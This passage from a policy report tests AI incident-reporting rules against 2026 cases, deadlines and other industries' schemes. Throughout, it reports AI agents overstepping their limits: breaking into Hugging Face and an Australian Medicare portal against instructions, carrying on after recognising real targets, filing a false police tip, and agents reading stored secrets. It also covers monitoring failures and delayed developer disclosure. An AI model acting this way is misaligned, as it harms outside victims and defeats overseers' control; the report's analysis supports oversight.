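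"Unclear" can mean that a fact is missing, which the developer may be able to supply. It can also mean that the rule depends on a word such as "serious" or "significant", in which case more investigation won't help and somebody has to redraft the rule.

The hardest part of the test is deciding which past events deserved a report. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, who said that what counts as an "incident" depends on the discipline and institution of the person defining it. Definitions differed on whether to include near misses, deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, and diffuse effects such as rapid job losses from automation. Two sensible panels could therefore produce different lists, and the same rule could score well against one list and badly against the other. I would publish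 both scores. The Future Society favours a broad definition under which companies must report severe incidents and may report near misses. A tester could score mandatory and voluntary reporting separately.

Needless reports deserve as much attention as misses, because ordinary events far outnumber serious ones. When Anthropic searched its security tests in July, it found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs. A trigger that caught all six but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would have produced about 141 needless reports, and only 4% of all its reports would have concerned an intrusion.

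### Eleven cases against three triggers

The table below applies three triggers to eleven cases that became public in 2026. It reflects this report's reading of the published accounts and is not an official finding. Cal OES is the only authority known to have ruled on any of these questions, and it decided that OpenAI did not have to report under SB 53.

"Yes" means the published facts appear to meet the whole trigger, and "no" means they plainly fail part of it. The AI Act column covers only the definition of a serious incident and sets aside the dispute over models still in testing. A "yes" for the federal control incident does not create a legal duty.

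| Case | SB 53: critical safety incident | AI Act: serious incident | Federal agencies: control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Unclear: falsified transcripts might count as deception | Unclear: agents took private data, but "serious" has no measure | Yes: agents attacked an outside company against instructions |
| Anthropic: three organisations | No: data theft without injury | Unclear: a model reached live records of unknown content | Yes: one model carried on after recognising real targets |
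| OpenAI: website in Irregular's test | No: no injury reported | Unclear: harm to the site not described | Unclear: the model may have taken the site for its assigned target |
| Meta: company in Irregular's test | No: no injury reported | Unclear: no account of the damage | Unclear: the company shared the fictional target's name |
| Google: three companies | No: no injury reported | No: models reportedly retrieved nothing | Yes: two of the companies were not the named target |
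| OpenAI: online services in AISI's test | No: no injury reported | No: no lasting effect reported | Yes: the model used a stray token and opened accounts |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | No: no injury reported | Unclear: extent of the breach unpublished | Yes: an agent entered a government system |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | No: no injury reported | Unclear: the company disputes the attempted attack | Unclear: the same dispute |
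| OpenAI: German wiki | No: no injury reported | No: edits to a dormant site | Yes: agents used an outside site to coordinate |
| Anthropic: visa forms | No: officials processed none | No: officials processed none | Yes: the model left its practice form for the real one |
| Anthropic: police tip | No: a spam filter stopped it | No: a spam filter stopped it | Unclear: the ban on false statements was only implied |
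| **Total** | **0 yes, 1 unclear, 10 no** | **0 yes, 6 unclear, 5 no** | **7 yes, 4 unclear, 0 no** |

Several cells are open to challenge. Bastians and Herbosch would answer "yes" for Hugging Face under the AI Act. Google could argue that its models treated all three companies as part of the simulation, which would change a "yes" in the last column to "unclear".

Five of the six "unclear" answers under the AI Act are unclear because nobody has published the relevant facts. The companies concerned could probably resolve them quickly, so the definition may work better for developers than for outsiders. The sixth, for Hugging Face, would stay unclear even with more facts about the stolen data, because a reader would still have to guess how much harm counts as serious.

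The totals are not a ranking, because the table does not show which events deserved a report. Someone who thinks a tip caught by a spam filter did not need reporting would count SB 53's "no" there as a success. The federal definition has no entries in the "no" column, but that could mean it covers nearly everything.

Three hypothetical events show the risk. An agent told to edit one file also tidies up the file next to it. An agent with a one-hour limit runs for 70 minutes. An agent told to work offline tries to download a manual, and a filter blocks it. SB 53 and the AI Act clearly exclude all three. Under the federal definition, whether the first two are reportable depends entirely on the meaning of "significant", and the blocked download could be a near miss if there was a foreseeable risk that the agent would get out. A busy laboratory might see events like these every day.

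### Hidden cases, shared causes and hindsight

The table can't include undisclosed cases, which probably differ in kind from the known ones. Developers and testers were mostly searching for break-ins, and that is mostly what they found. A model quietly misleading its developer or an unnoticed theft of model weights would be harder to find, and parts of SB 53 are meant to catch such cases.

Eleven cases are also very few. If a trigger misses a share *m* of all relevant events, its chance of catching all of *n* independent events is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With 11 events, that chance stays above 5% until *m* reaches about 24%. So even a trigger with a clear "yes" in every row might miss nearly a quarter of future events.

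The rows aren't independent either, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had models in Irregular's flawed test environments. Merging those four rows leaves eight separate causes, which raises the possible miss rate to about 31%. Splitting the rows by victim instead would give 15 cases and falsely suggest more evidence. Sidhu and colleagues say the field hasn't settled when repeated failures count as one incident. A tester has to choose a counting rule before seeing the totals.

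Hindsight affects the people reading incident files as well as the files themselves. On 13 July, Hugging Face knew that an unidentified intruder had held administrator-level access to several of its clusters. Readers now also know that the intrusion injured no one and left the company's public models intact, which makes it easier for them to call the event minor.

The timing of the definitions matters most for the last column. The agencies published their definitions on 16 October, and all eleven cases were public by 9 October. Because the agencies could already have read about these cases, fitting them does not test the definitions.

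### Held-out cases

The remedy is to judge a rule on incidents that its drafters could not have known about. All eleven incidents meet that condition for both the AI Act, adopted in 2024, and SB 53, adopted in 2025. SB 53's ten clear "no" answers therefore show that the law does not cover the kind of incident that developers disclosed in its first year. Its defenders can say that it was never meant to, because it addresses catastrophes. Counting cases cannot settle that argument, which is about the law's purpose.

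The 2026 cases are also held out for the April study, and two of them are useful tests of its flowchart. For Hugging Face, the result depends on whether OpenAI had a "confirmed ability" to shut its agents down. OpenAI stopped them within hours once it tried, but during the week before that, nobody could have confirmed that it was able to. One reader would escalate at once, while another would continue through the questions and probably reach an alert, since Anthropic's cases showed that other developers could suffer similar failures.

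The flowchart handles the Medicare breach less well. Australia learned of the breach only after 84 days, and few events of the year called more clearly for one country to notify another. Yet the known harm occurred only in Australia and had apparently stopped spreading, so the question about spread would not lead to escalation, and the flowchart would probably produce an alert at most. Gomez and colleagues do recommend planning in advance for incidents that are caused in one country and discovered in another, but none of the eight questions covers this directly. Their original ten incidents did not reveal this gap.

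The table has no held-out cases for the federal definition, so the next disclosure will be its first fair test. Even then, the publication date may not show whether the drafters already knew of the case. Google says it told federal authorities about its models' intrusions, so officials may have known of cases before the public did. A tester would need to ask which cases the drafters had seen.

Drafters who don't want to wait can set some past cases aside for testing before they start writing. They should divide the cases by cause. If Google's intrusions were in the drafting half and Meta's in the testing half, the drafters would already have seen the flaw they were testing for. It would also help to publish the expected answers for a range of invented events along with the rule, so that nobody can reinterpret a vague word once a real case occurs.

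### What a tabletop exercise can add

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency as new facts reach them. The federal practices recommend that developers include drills in their preparation, according to National Law Review. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST expects tabletop exercises to help it find the most urgent gaps in its guidance.

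A real case shows how one company behaved once, whereas an exercise can put the same event to ten companies. Suppose that on the first day of the scenario an alert shows unusual traffic, on the third an outside firm announces a break-in by an unknown agent, and on the fifth an engineer finds that firm's password in the test logs. Each team writes down when it thinks the reporting clock started and drafts its first notice. If half of them choose the third day and half the fifth, the rule's wording probably caused the disagreement.

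Exercises can also cover events missing from the record. None of the 2026 cases in the table involved stolen weights or help with a biological weapon, which are among the situations where Gomez and colleagues would least want to wait for proof of harm. Exercises also put people under time pressure, which reading old files does not. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. They also said, according to ExecutiveGov, that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several services. A team might spend the first day of a 72-hour reporting period finding out what to switch off.

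A more demanding test would be to plant simulated incidents in a developer's logs without telling the staff who monitor them. Past incidents can't be used to estimate how many go unnoticed, because someone noticed each of them. If staff found 12 of 20 planted incidents, that would suggest they were missing about 40% of similar real ones. Planting trivial events as well would show how many needless reports the same staff would send.

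No exercise reproduces the consequences of reporting. Participants don't have to deal with lawsuits, customers or newspapers, so a company that files promptly in a rehearsal may still hesitate to report an incident with a real victim.

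## Reporting deadlines compared with the delays in the 2026 cases

An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it in September. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the intrusion and another month to tell anyone. A reporting deadline can shorten the second delay, but it usually doesn't affect how long it takes to notice an intrusion.

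### When the clock starts

Four dates matter in any case. The event is when the intrusion happens. Detection is when the first sign of it, such as an alert, reaches the company. Recognition is when someone there understands that the sign points to an incident the rule covers. The report is when an authority or a victim is notified. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got into production systems on 11 July, an alert reached OpenAI's staff on 19 July, and on 20 July they connected it with the intrusion and told Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also treats detection and triage, investigation, and external reporting as separate steps.

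Most of the deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. California's 15-day and 24-hour periods run from discovery, and the seven days in Representative Moran's bill run from knowledge or reasonable belief. The EU's AI Act sets no fixed period and requires reporting "without undue delay". The EU's Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It makes most sense to count these from when the provider has evidence that its model was involved, since the first report must describe that evidence. Fischer and Presta give 72 hours for New York and Illinois, which the comparisons below also count from discovery.

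"Discovery" could mean detection or recognition. The two were a day apart in July, but the gap can be much longer, and a company will prefer the later date.

### The Hugging Face dates

The table shows when a report would have been due under four deadlines. It compares only lengths of time, because some of the laws did not cover the intrusion or were not yet in force.

| Deadline | Counted from OpenAI's finding on 20 July | Counted from the start of the attack on 11 July |
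|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 21 July | 12 July |
| 72 hours | 23 July | 14 July |
| 5 days | 25 July | 16 July |
| 15 days | 4 August | 26 July |

OpenAI published its statement on 21 July. That was within every deadline if the time is counted from OpenAI's finding, although whether it was within the 24-hour deadline depends on the exact hour. Only the 15-day deadline was still open if the time is counted from the attack, and the other three would have passed before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

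A reporting deadline that runs from the incident itself would give developers a strong reason to monitor their models. But a company that discovered an old incident would already have missed the deadline and would have to admit this by reporting it, so some companies would stay silent.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the days from the attack to the public statement. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company told Hugging Face a day before that statement, within hours of finding the connection. Most of the delay therefore came from slow detection.

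The public statement was also not a filing, which goes to a named office, contains the information the law requires and leaves a record officials can act on. OpenAI's statement did not give the date of the intrusion, which California's short form requires. The company's notice to the European Commission is undated, so it can't show whether the company would have met a deadline either.

A deadline might have mattered more for events before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI's staff discovered that the agents had taken over an internal server. If a binding rule had covered control incidents, a 72-hour report would have been due on 8 July and a five-day report on 10 July, both before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day report would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI learned of the intrusion anyway. An early report would have helped only if officials had read it at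 once and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests it had restarted on 7 July.

### Medicare, Philadelphia and Gemini

Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* dates OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare intrusion to 11 August, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, says the security team had documented it by 12 August. If the deadlines ran from 11 August, a 24-hour notice would have been due on 12 August, a 72-hour notice on 14 August, a five-day notice on 16 August and a 15-day notice on 26 August. OpenAI missed the last of these by 15 days. If they ran from the intrusion itself on 18 June, all four would have expired by 3 July, more than five weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

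The widely quoted figure of 84 days between the breach and the notice is one day too high because it counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. The gap is 83 days when both dates are in the same country's time. The calculations here still use the familiar dates.

Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 28 September, so a report would have been due on 29 September, 1 October, 3 October or 13 October, depending on the deadline. It told the police on 7 October, which would have met only the 15-day deadline. The tip was already 72 days old when Anthropic found it, so even a report within 24 hours would have reached the police 73 days after the tip, instead of 81.

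The effect of a deadline in Google's case depends mostly on when Google told the three companies, and that date is not known. Irregular had informed Google in late July, so even a 15-day deadline would have expired by the middle of August, about a month before Google publicly confirmed the May intrusions. If Google waited until September to tell the companies, a 72-hour deadline would have meant they were told at least a month earlier, but a deadline would have changed nothing if it told them in the first days of August.

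Suppose a company takes *D* days to discover an incident and then *W* days to give notice. A deadline of *L* days from discovery saves max(0, *W* − *L*) days if the company obeys it. This saving does not depend on *D*. The table applies this formula to the notices that developers gave to affected parties.

| Case | Event to discovery (*D*) | Discovery to notice (*W*) | Saved by a 72-hour deadline | Saved by a 15-day deadline |
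|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | None | None |
| Anthropic: three organisations | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | 3 days; one organisation not reached by then | None | None |
| OpenAI: New South Wales parks service | At least 91 days | 2 days | None | None |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 6 days | None |
| OpenAI: Medicare | 54 days | 30 days | 27 days | 15 days |
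| Google: three companies | About 8 to 13 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In a second Australian case, an OpenAI agent gathered fire statistics that the parks service had not made public. Cybernews reports that OpenAI learned of this on 29 September and notified the authorities on 1 October, after a 48-hour review. The state government believes the incident happened in June.

In the Hugging Face, parks service and Philadelphia cases, and in Anthropic's three intrusions, most or all of the delay came before discovery, so a shorter reporting deadline would have reduced it little. The Medicare case is the clear example of a company that knew about an incident and waited to report it, but even there a 72-hour deadline would have cut the total delay by only about a third.

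The German wiki case may belong in the same category as the Medicare case. The Next Web relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the agents' activity on the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. Since OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, it could argue that it had not recognised a reportable incident and that the reporting period had therefore not begun.

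These groups are based on discovery dates that the developers supplied, and a developer that waited too long to report has a reason to give a date later than the true one. A rule could require developers to state all four dates in every report and preserve the alerts behind them. An investigator could then check whether a company's software had flagged an incident before the discovery date the company reported.

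Anthropic has presented itself as quicker to report breaches than its rival. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company would have told the Australian government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Anthropic had by then known about the Philadelphia tip for about a week and had not yet told the police.

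### An early partial notice or a later complete one

OpenAI attributed its month of silence to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explanation has some merit, because a company that sends a warning after every first suspicion will alarm some people for nothing. OpenAI's review found activity on four Australian websites, and not all of it was serious. For example, according to the company's findings, summarised in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), agents tried and failed to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the material they downloaded there appears to have been public.

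But even after a month, OpenAI's notice was incomplete. It was five paragraphs long, and OpenAI could presumably have written it in August. It may also have been inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the email, which Information Age quotes, that the review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its later statement, as Gibson summarises it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Either the review was still unfinished after a month or OpenAI was using "credentials" in two senses.

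Meanwhile, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about. Publishing a security flaw before its owner has fixed it can help attackers, which is a good reason to delay a public announcement but not to keep the flaw from the owner. OpenAI's disclosure framework of 16 September puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That pace may suit publication, but victims need to be told sooner. OpenAI also had an easy chance to tell the government on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister but did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

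OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Sydney hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. By then the delay was a scandal, so OpenAI had little to lose by admitting this. Its notice about the parks service, sent two days after discovery, is better evidence that the company had changed its practice, at least while it was under scrutiny in Australia.

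Early notices have weaknesses too, and the Medicare email shows several. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on the fifth day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard after nine days. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). If OpenAI had sent the same email to the same inbox on 14 August, and it had moved just as slowly, the prime minister's office would still have known nearly four weeks sooner, by about 23 August. A named contact and a subject line saying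 that an AI agent had broken in would probably have eliminated most of that nine-day delay.

Early accounts also contain mistakes. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, while it was still working out the effect on customers, and added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Dubach records that the company then corrected the stated length of the campaign, its description of the datasets and, on 30 July, its account of which third parties were involved. An error about third parties can hurt an innocent company, but this one concerned details that appeared after the first notice, which had been suitably vague.

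OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case in stages. It labelled its July statement "preliminary findings" and added updates on 28 and 29 July. Its full 37-page report came out on 26 August, alongside 91 pages from METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Under a rule that accepted only finished reports, an authority might have waited the 37 days between OpenAI's finding and that date. The full reports are far more useful for preventing another intrusion, but a victim needs to know within days which passwords to change. The EU's Code calls for both early notice and a full report.

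### Monitoring and searching old logs

In most of the 2026 cases, faster detection would have reduced reporting delays more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review what it described as "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for the same reason. No rule required either review, and without the attack the Australian government might still not know about the Medicare intrusion.

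A law could require such searches at regular intervals. If a developer searched its logs every 30 days and the search worked, no incident would stay hidden for much more than 30 days, and the average incident would stay hidden for about 15. The Philadelphia police would have heard at least 42 days sooner, compared with six days sooner under a 72-hour deadline. Australia would have heard about the Medicare incident at least 24 days sooner, about the same gain as from the deadline. Searches and deadlines shorten different parts of the delay, so the days saved by each can be added together.

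A duty to search logs for incidents relies on the weak assumption that the search will find them. OpenAI's review had identified four Australian websites by mid-August, but the company says it became aware of the parks service case only on 29 September. It also concedes that it became better at spotting this kind of behaviour with hindsight. A search finds only what somebody has thought to look for, which is a reason to search the same logs again when a new kind of incident comes to light. OpenAI told the Sydney hearing that it was reviewing tests back to November 2025, so a duty to search also needs to require developers to keep their logs.

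A victim's logs may be gone by the time notice of an intrusion arrives. At least 93 days passed between the parks service intrusion and the notice, longer than the 90 days that TechRadar's columnist considers typical for keeping logs. Victims' monitoring can also fail. Australia is investigating why its systems did not detect the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

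Live monitoring would be faster than any search. After the July attack, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its commercial products, which it had not used in the test, on a sample of the agents' records. It found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests OpenAI could have detected the attack as it happened, although the company tried the system on records it already knew were bad and did not say how many false alarms it would raise on ordinary ones.

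OpenAI has since introduced alarms for unauthorised internet activity during training. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* credits the new measures with the 48-hour notice about the parks service. They may have sped up the notice, but they did not detect the June event itself. OpenAI found it in its wider review of past activity, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*.

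An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Axios reports that the tests were still running on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had removed the agents, when agents got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Throughout this period, OpenAI would have met a monitoring duty that required only the software. The duty would also need to include rules on who must review an alert, how soon, and who has the authority to stop a test.

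## Near misses, legal protection and investigation: evidence from other industries

OpenAI's staff noticed several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the published accounts do not mention the company telling any authority at the time. Older industries have built systems to collect warnings like these. Wei and Heim compare how such systems work in nine American case studies, ranging from nuclear power to pesticides, but they do not weigh costs against benefits, so their work can't settle whether AI needs one.

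### Near misses, mandates and regulators

In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. A rule that required reports only of major harm would have missed more than 99% of these incidents.

Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event, whereas the hospital figures imply between four and five. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what people count as a near miss. AI developers would also have to decide whether to count one each time a filter blocked an agent.

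Near-miss systems in these industries tend to be voluntary, and researchers broadly agree that the systems should not punish people who report their own near misses. Mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm. Hospitals must report the worst incidents to state agencies, airlines must report certain accidents, and medical device makers must report malfunctions.

Some evidence suggests that these mandates work. By one estimate, device makers that are legally required to report supply 90% of the reports in the main US database on medical products, though this doesn't show how many events they leave out. Another study found that consumers' identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Wei and Heim suggest that this requirement may have deterred careless practices.

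Regulators usually receive the mandatory reports because they can act on them. Agencies without enforcement powers more often run the reporting systems meant for learning from incidents, partly because people trust an office that can't fine them. Regulators can also have a reason not to look for incidents, since a long list of failures may reflect badly on their supervision.

### Aviation's confidential reports

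Suppose an airline pilot descends 300 feet below the assigned altitude, with no other aircraft nearby, then notices and climbs back. The pilot can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that governs the system, invites pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else to report actual or potential safety problems.

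NASA removes identifying details from the report, and the FAA cannot use it in enforcement, with certain exceptions. If the FAA learns of the altitude error from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty. *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, by the law firm Shackelford, explains that the waiver covers only inadvertent violations and excludes crimes and accidents. The pilot must also file promptly; an earlier version of the circular required filing within ten days of the incident.

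The protection is less certain than it sounds, because a pilot can't always know in advance whether a mistake will count as inadvertent. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals as well as investigating accidents, upheld a refusal to waive the sanction. The board accepted that the conduct had not been deliberate but held that it was not inadvertent either.

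According to NASA, its staff analyse the reports and send alert bulletins and information notices to regulators and companies that can act on a hazard. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, or 408 per working day, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, now reports more than 10,000 a month and a total above 2.3 million. These numbers show that people are willing to report, but not whether flying has become safer or more dangerous, because people choose what to report and the same hazard may produce many reports.

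Under its voluntary disclosure policy, the FAA also forgoes civil penalties when a company detects its own violation, promptly discloses it and corrects it. This policy is a closer model for AI developers than the pilots' scheme, because the reporting duties in AI law fall on companies.

The railways tried to copy the pilots' scheme and largely failed. Their regulator set up a confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. NASA says in a federal filing on omb.report that it was chosen to run both schemes because the public trusts it as an independent party between regulator and industry, but that trust was evidently not enough to make the railway scheme work. Wei and Heim credit part of the aviation scheme's success to the FAA involving the industry early in its design.

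### Cybersecurity reports under CIRCIA

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) shows how long a mandatory reporting scheme can take to come into force. Congress passed it in 2022. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, proposed rules in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, after missing a September target. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies had objected to the scope, cost and overlap with other federal rules. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

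The rule would generally apply to companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology. A covered company would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It would add to the report as it learned more. The incident must actually jeopardise a system or its information, so an attack that the company's defences stopped outright would not count.

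Hugging Face had cut off the intruders by 13 July. If the rule had been in force and had covered the company, a report would have been due by 16 July at the latest, the day Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The government would have learned that an unknown agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI might also have had to file a report in early July, when its agents took control of one of its own servers. But it could have argued that its own software had not acted "without lawful authority", the phrase in the rule's definition.

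CISA's 2024 estimates are among the few public figures on the cost of running a large reporting scheme. Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity* reports that the agency expected the rule to cover 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the federal government. That is about $6,650 per report for industry and $5,700 for the government. Both averages include the cost of setting up and running the scheme, so each additional report would presumably cost less.

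The number of reports is about two-thirds of the number of covered organisations. Utility Dive interprets this to mean that two-thirds of the organisations will report, but the total includes follow-ups and repeat reports from the same organisation, so the share that ever report should be smaller. SecurityWeek puts the expected number at about 25,000 reports a year, or roughly 100 per working day, a quarter of what NASA's aviation staff handled in 2023.

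The value of this spending depends on what CISA does with the reports. In *CIRCIA*, a briefing for Congress, Jaikaran (2024) compares the $2.6 billion total with the estimated $450 billion that cybercrime would cost the United States in 2024 alone. At about $245 million a year, the scheme would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by roughly 0.05%. Jaikaran also asks whether CISA can turn the reports into useful intelligence, which nobody can know until they arrive.

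### A trigger based on the developer's own claims

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Alejandro Ortega (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a trigger that doesn't list harms. The proposal would require a developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system to the public. This is a type of safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It starts with a broad claim, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber threat, and divides it into narrower claims that the developer supports with evidence.

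An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. One of Ortega's example claims is that the system can't help a technically skilled user who is not a security specialist find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Suppose a student with no security training uses the system to do this on a practice machine a week after release, and publishes the result. Nobody has lost anything, and neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act would obviously require a report. Under Ortega's rule, the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovery.

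Once notified, the agency could coordinate an emergency response to contain the danger. To find the cause, it could run extensive tests on the system, gain some access to the model's internal workings and read the developer's documents and technical results. It could then require all relevant developers, not only the one that reported, to improve their safety and security procedures. Ortega borrows these powers from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Ortega intends the regime only for extreme threats, with little burden on developers whose systems don't pose them.

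The proposal would catch many near misses, because an event can disprove a safety claim without hurting anyone. It would also give a regulator a fixed baseline to compare an event with, because a national security case would record what the developer had previously claimed. SB 53 requires a "materially increased" risk but sets no baseline for measuring the increase.

But the developer writes the baseline, and the less it claims in its case, the fewer events could weaken that case and trigger a report. The agency would therefore need to review cases before release and reject vague ones. The trigger could also produce too many reports, since almost any new research on a model's abilities might slightly weaken some claim, and the developer would have only 24 hours to decide whether it does.

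Ortega limits the proposal to publicly deployed systems, although a footnote says developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use. The rule would not have covered the prototype that carried out most of the July intrusion, because it was never released. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the result for that model would depend on the wording of its case. The intrusion would have seriously weakened a claim that the model couldn't attack real companies without human direction, but not a claim that its filters prevented such attacks, because OpenAI had turned the filters off for the test.

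### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara published on 18 September 2026, starts from the year's intrusions. GovAI, a research organisation, observes that the public learned of them from independent researchers, developers, breached companies and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It makes seven recommendations:

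1. Include near misses in mandatory reporting. Otherwise an important safety failure can stay below the legal threshold, where California officials placed the Hugging Face case.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. As far as the published accounts show, this is when the 2026 intrusions happened.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. GovAI credits the voluntary inquiries with concrete lessons but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. OpenAI, for example, set the period that METR could examine.
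4. Require more reliable attribution of agents. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Investigators relied on OpenAI's transcripts to work out what the agents had done and why.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Companies often cite fear of liability as a reason for silence.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not make developers routinely share what they learn.

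Experience in other industries supports some of these measures more strongly than others. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a well-known model for independent investigation, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. It lets outside experts and companies take part in its inquiries, and companies have an incentive to join because they get access to information about the accident. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended a similar independent board to investigate significant AI incidents and issue safety recommendations.

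Near-miss reports tend to be voluntary in the nine industries, so requiring them departs from the usual practice. Wei and Heim also accept that such reports could be mandatory, so this isn't a decisive objection, but GovAI can't cite the aviation scheme as proof that requiring them would work.

Under the third recommendation, an event must be "sufficiently serious" to prompt an outside inquiry. If the developer makes that judgment, it has the same incentive to play the event down as it does under the present laws. An investigating body could avoid this problem by choosing cases itself from a wider set of reports.

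### The dispute over near misses and safe harbours

The Frontier Model Forum wants the law to require reports only of clearly defined events that meet concrete thresholds or cause specified kinds of harm. It argues that companies interpret vague definitions differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. It would leave most near misses and false alarms to voluntary sharing, which depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants expect penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

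The Forum already runs a scheme of this kind. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and "capabilities of concern", which include autonomy and the ability to attack computers. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements but doesn't describe them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, says the details of how companies implement and use the agreement are unclear.

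The 2026 cases provide little evidence that voluntary sharing can replace a duty to report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to the Forum, but according to the published accounts, the developers learned of the flaw in Irregular's tests from Irregular itself. Anthropic began its own search after OpenAI's public statement. The companies may have warned each other privately, but that confidentiality is also a drawback, because outsiders can't judge a scheme whose results they can't see.

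The Forum's argument about volume is stronger. The federal definition of a near miss, which is based on a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk, could cover many of the blocked actions that a developer sees each day. NASA's experience suggests that an office with enough staff can handle thousands of reports a month, but a person decided that each of those reports was worth writing. Software that filed a report each time a filter blocked an agent would not make that judgement. A mandatory rule could cover near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm, as Representative Moran's bill does, and leave ordinary blocked actions to a voluntary channel.

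Advocates of broad duties and liability have the stronger argument about companies that stay silent. A company that hides an intrusion avoids embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, so it needs a reason to report. Penalties for failing to report may provide one, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Liability for the intrusion itself also gives the developer a reason to secure its tests. A safe harbour that removed this liability would reduce the developer's incentive to be careful.

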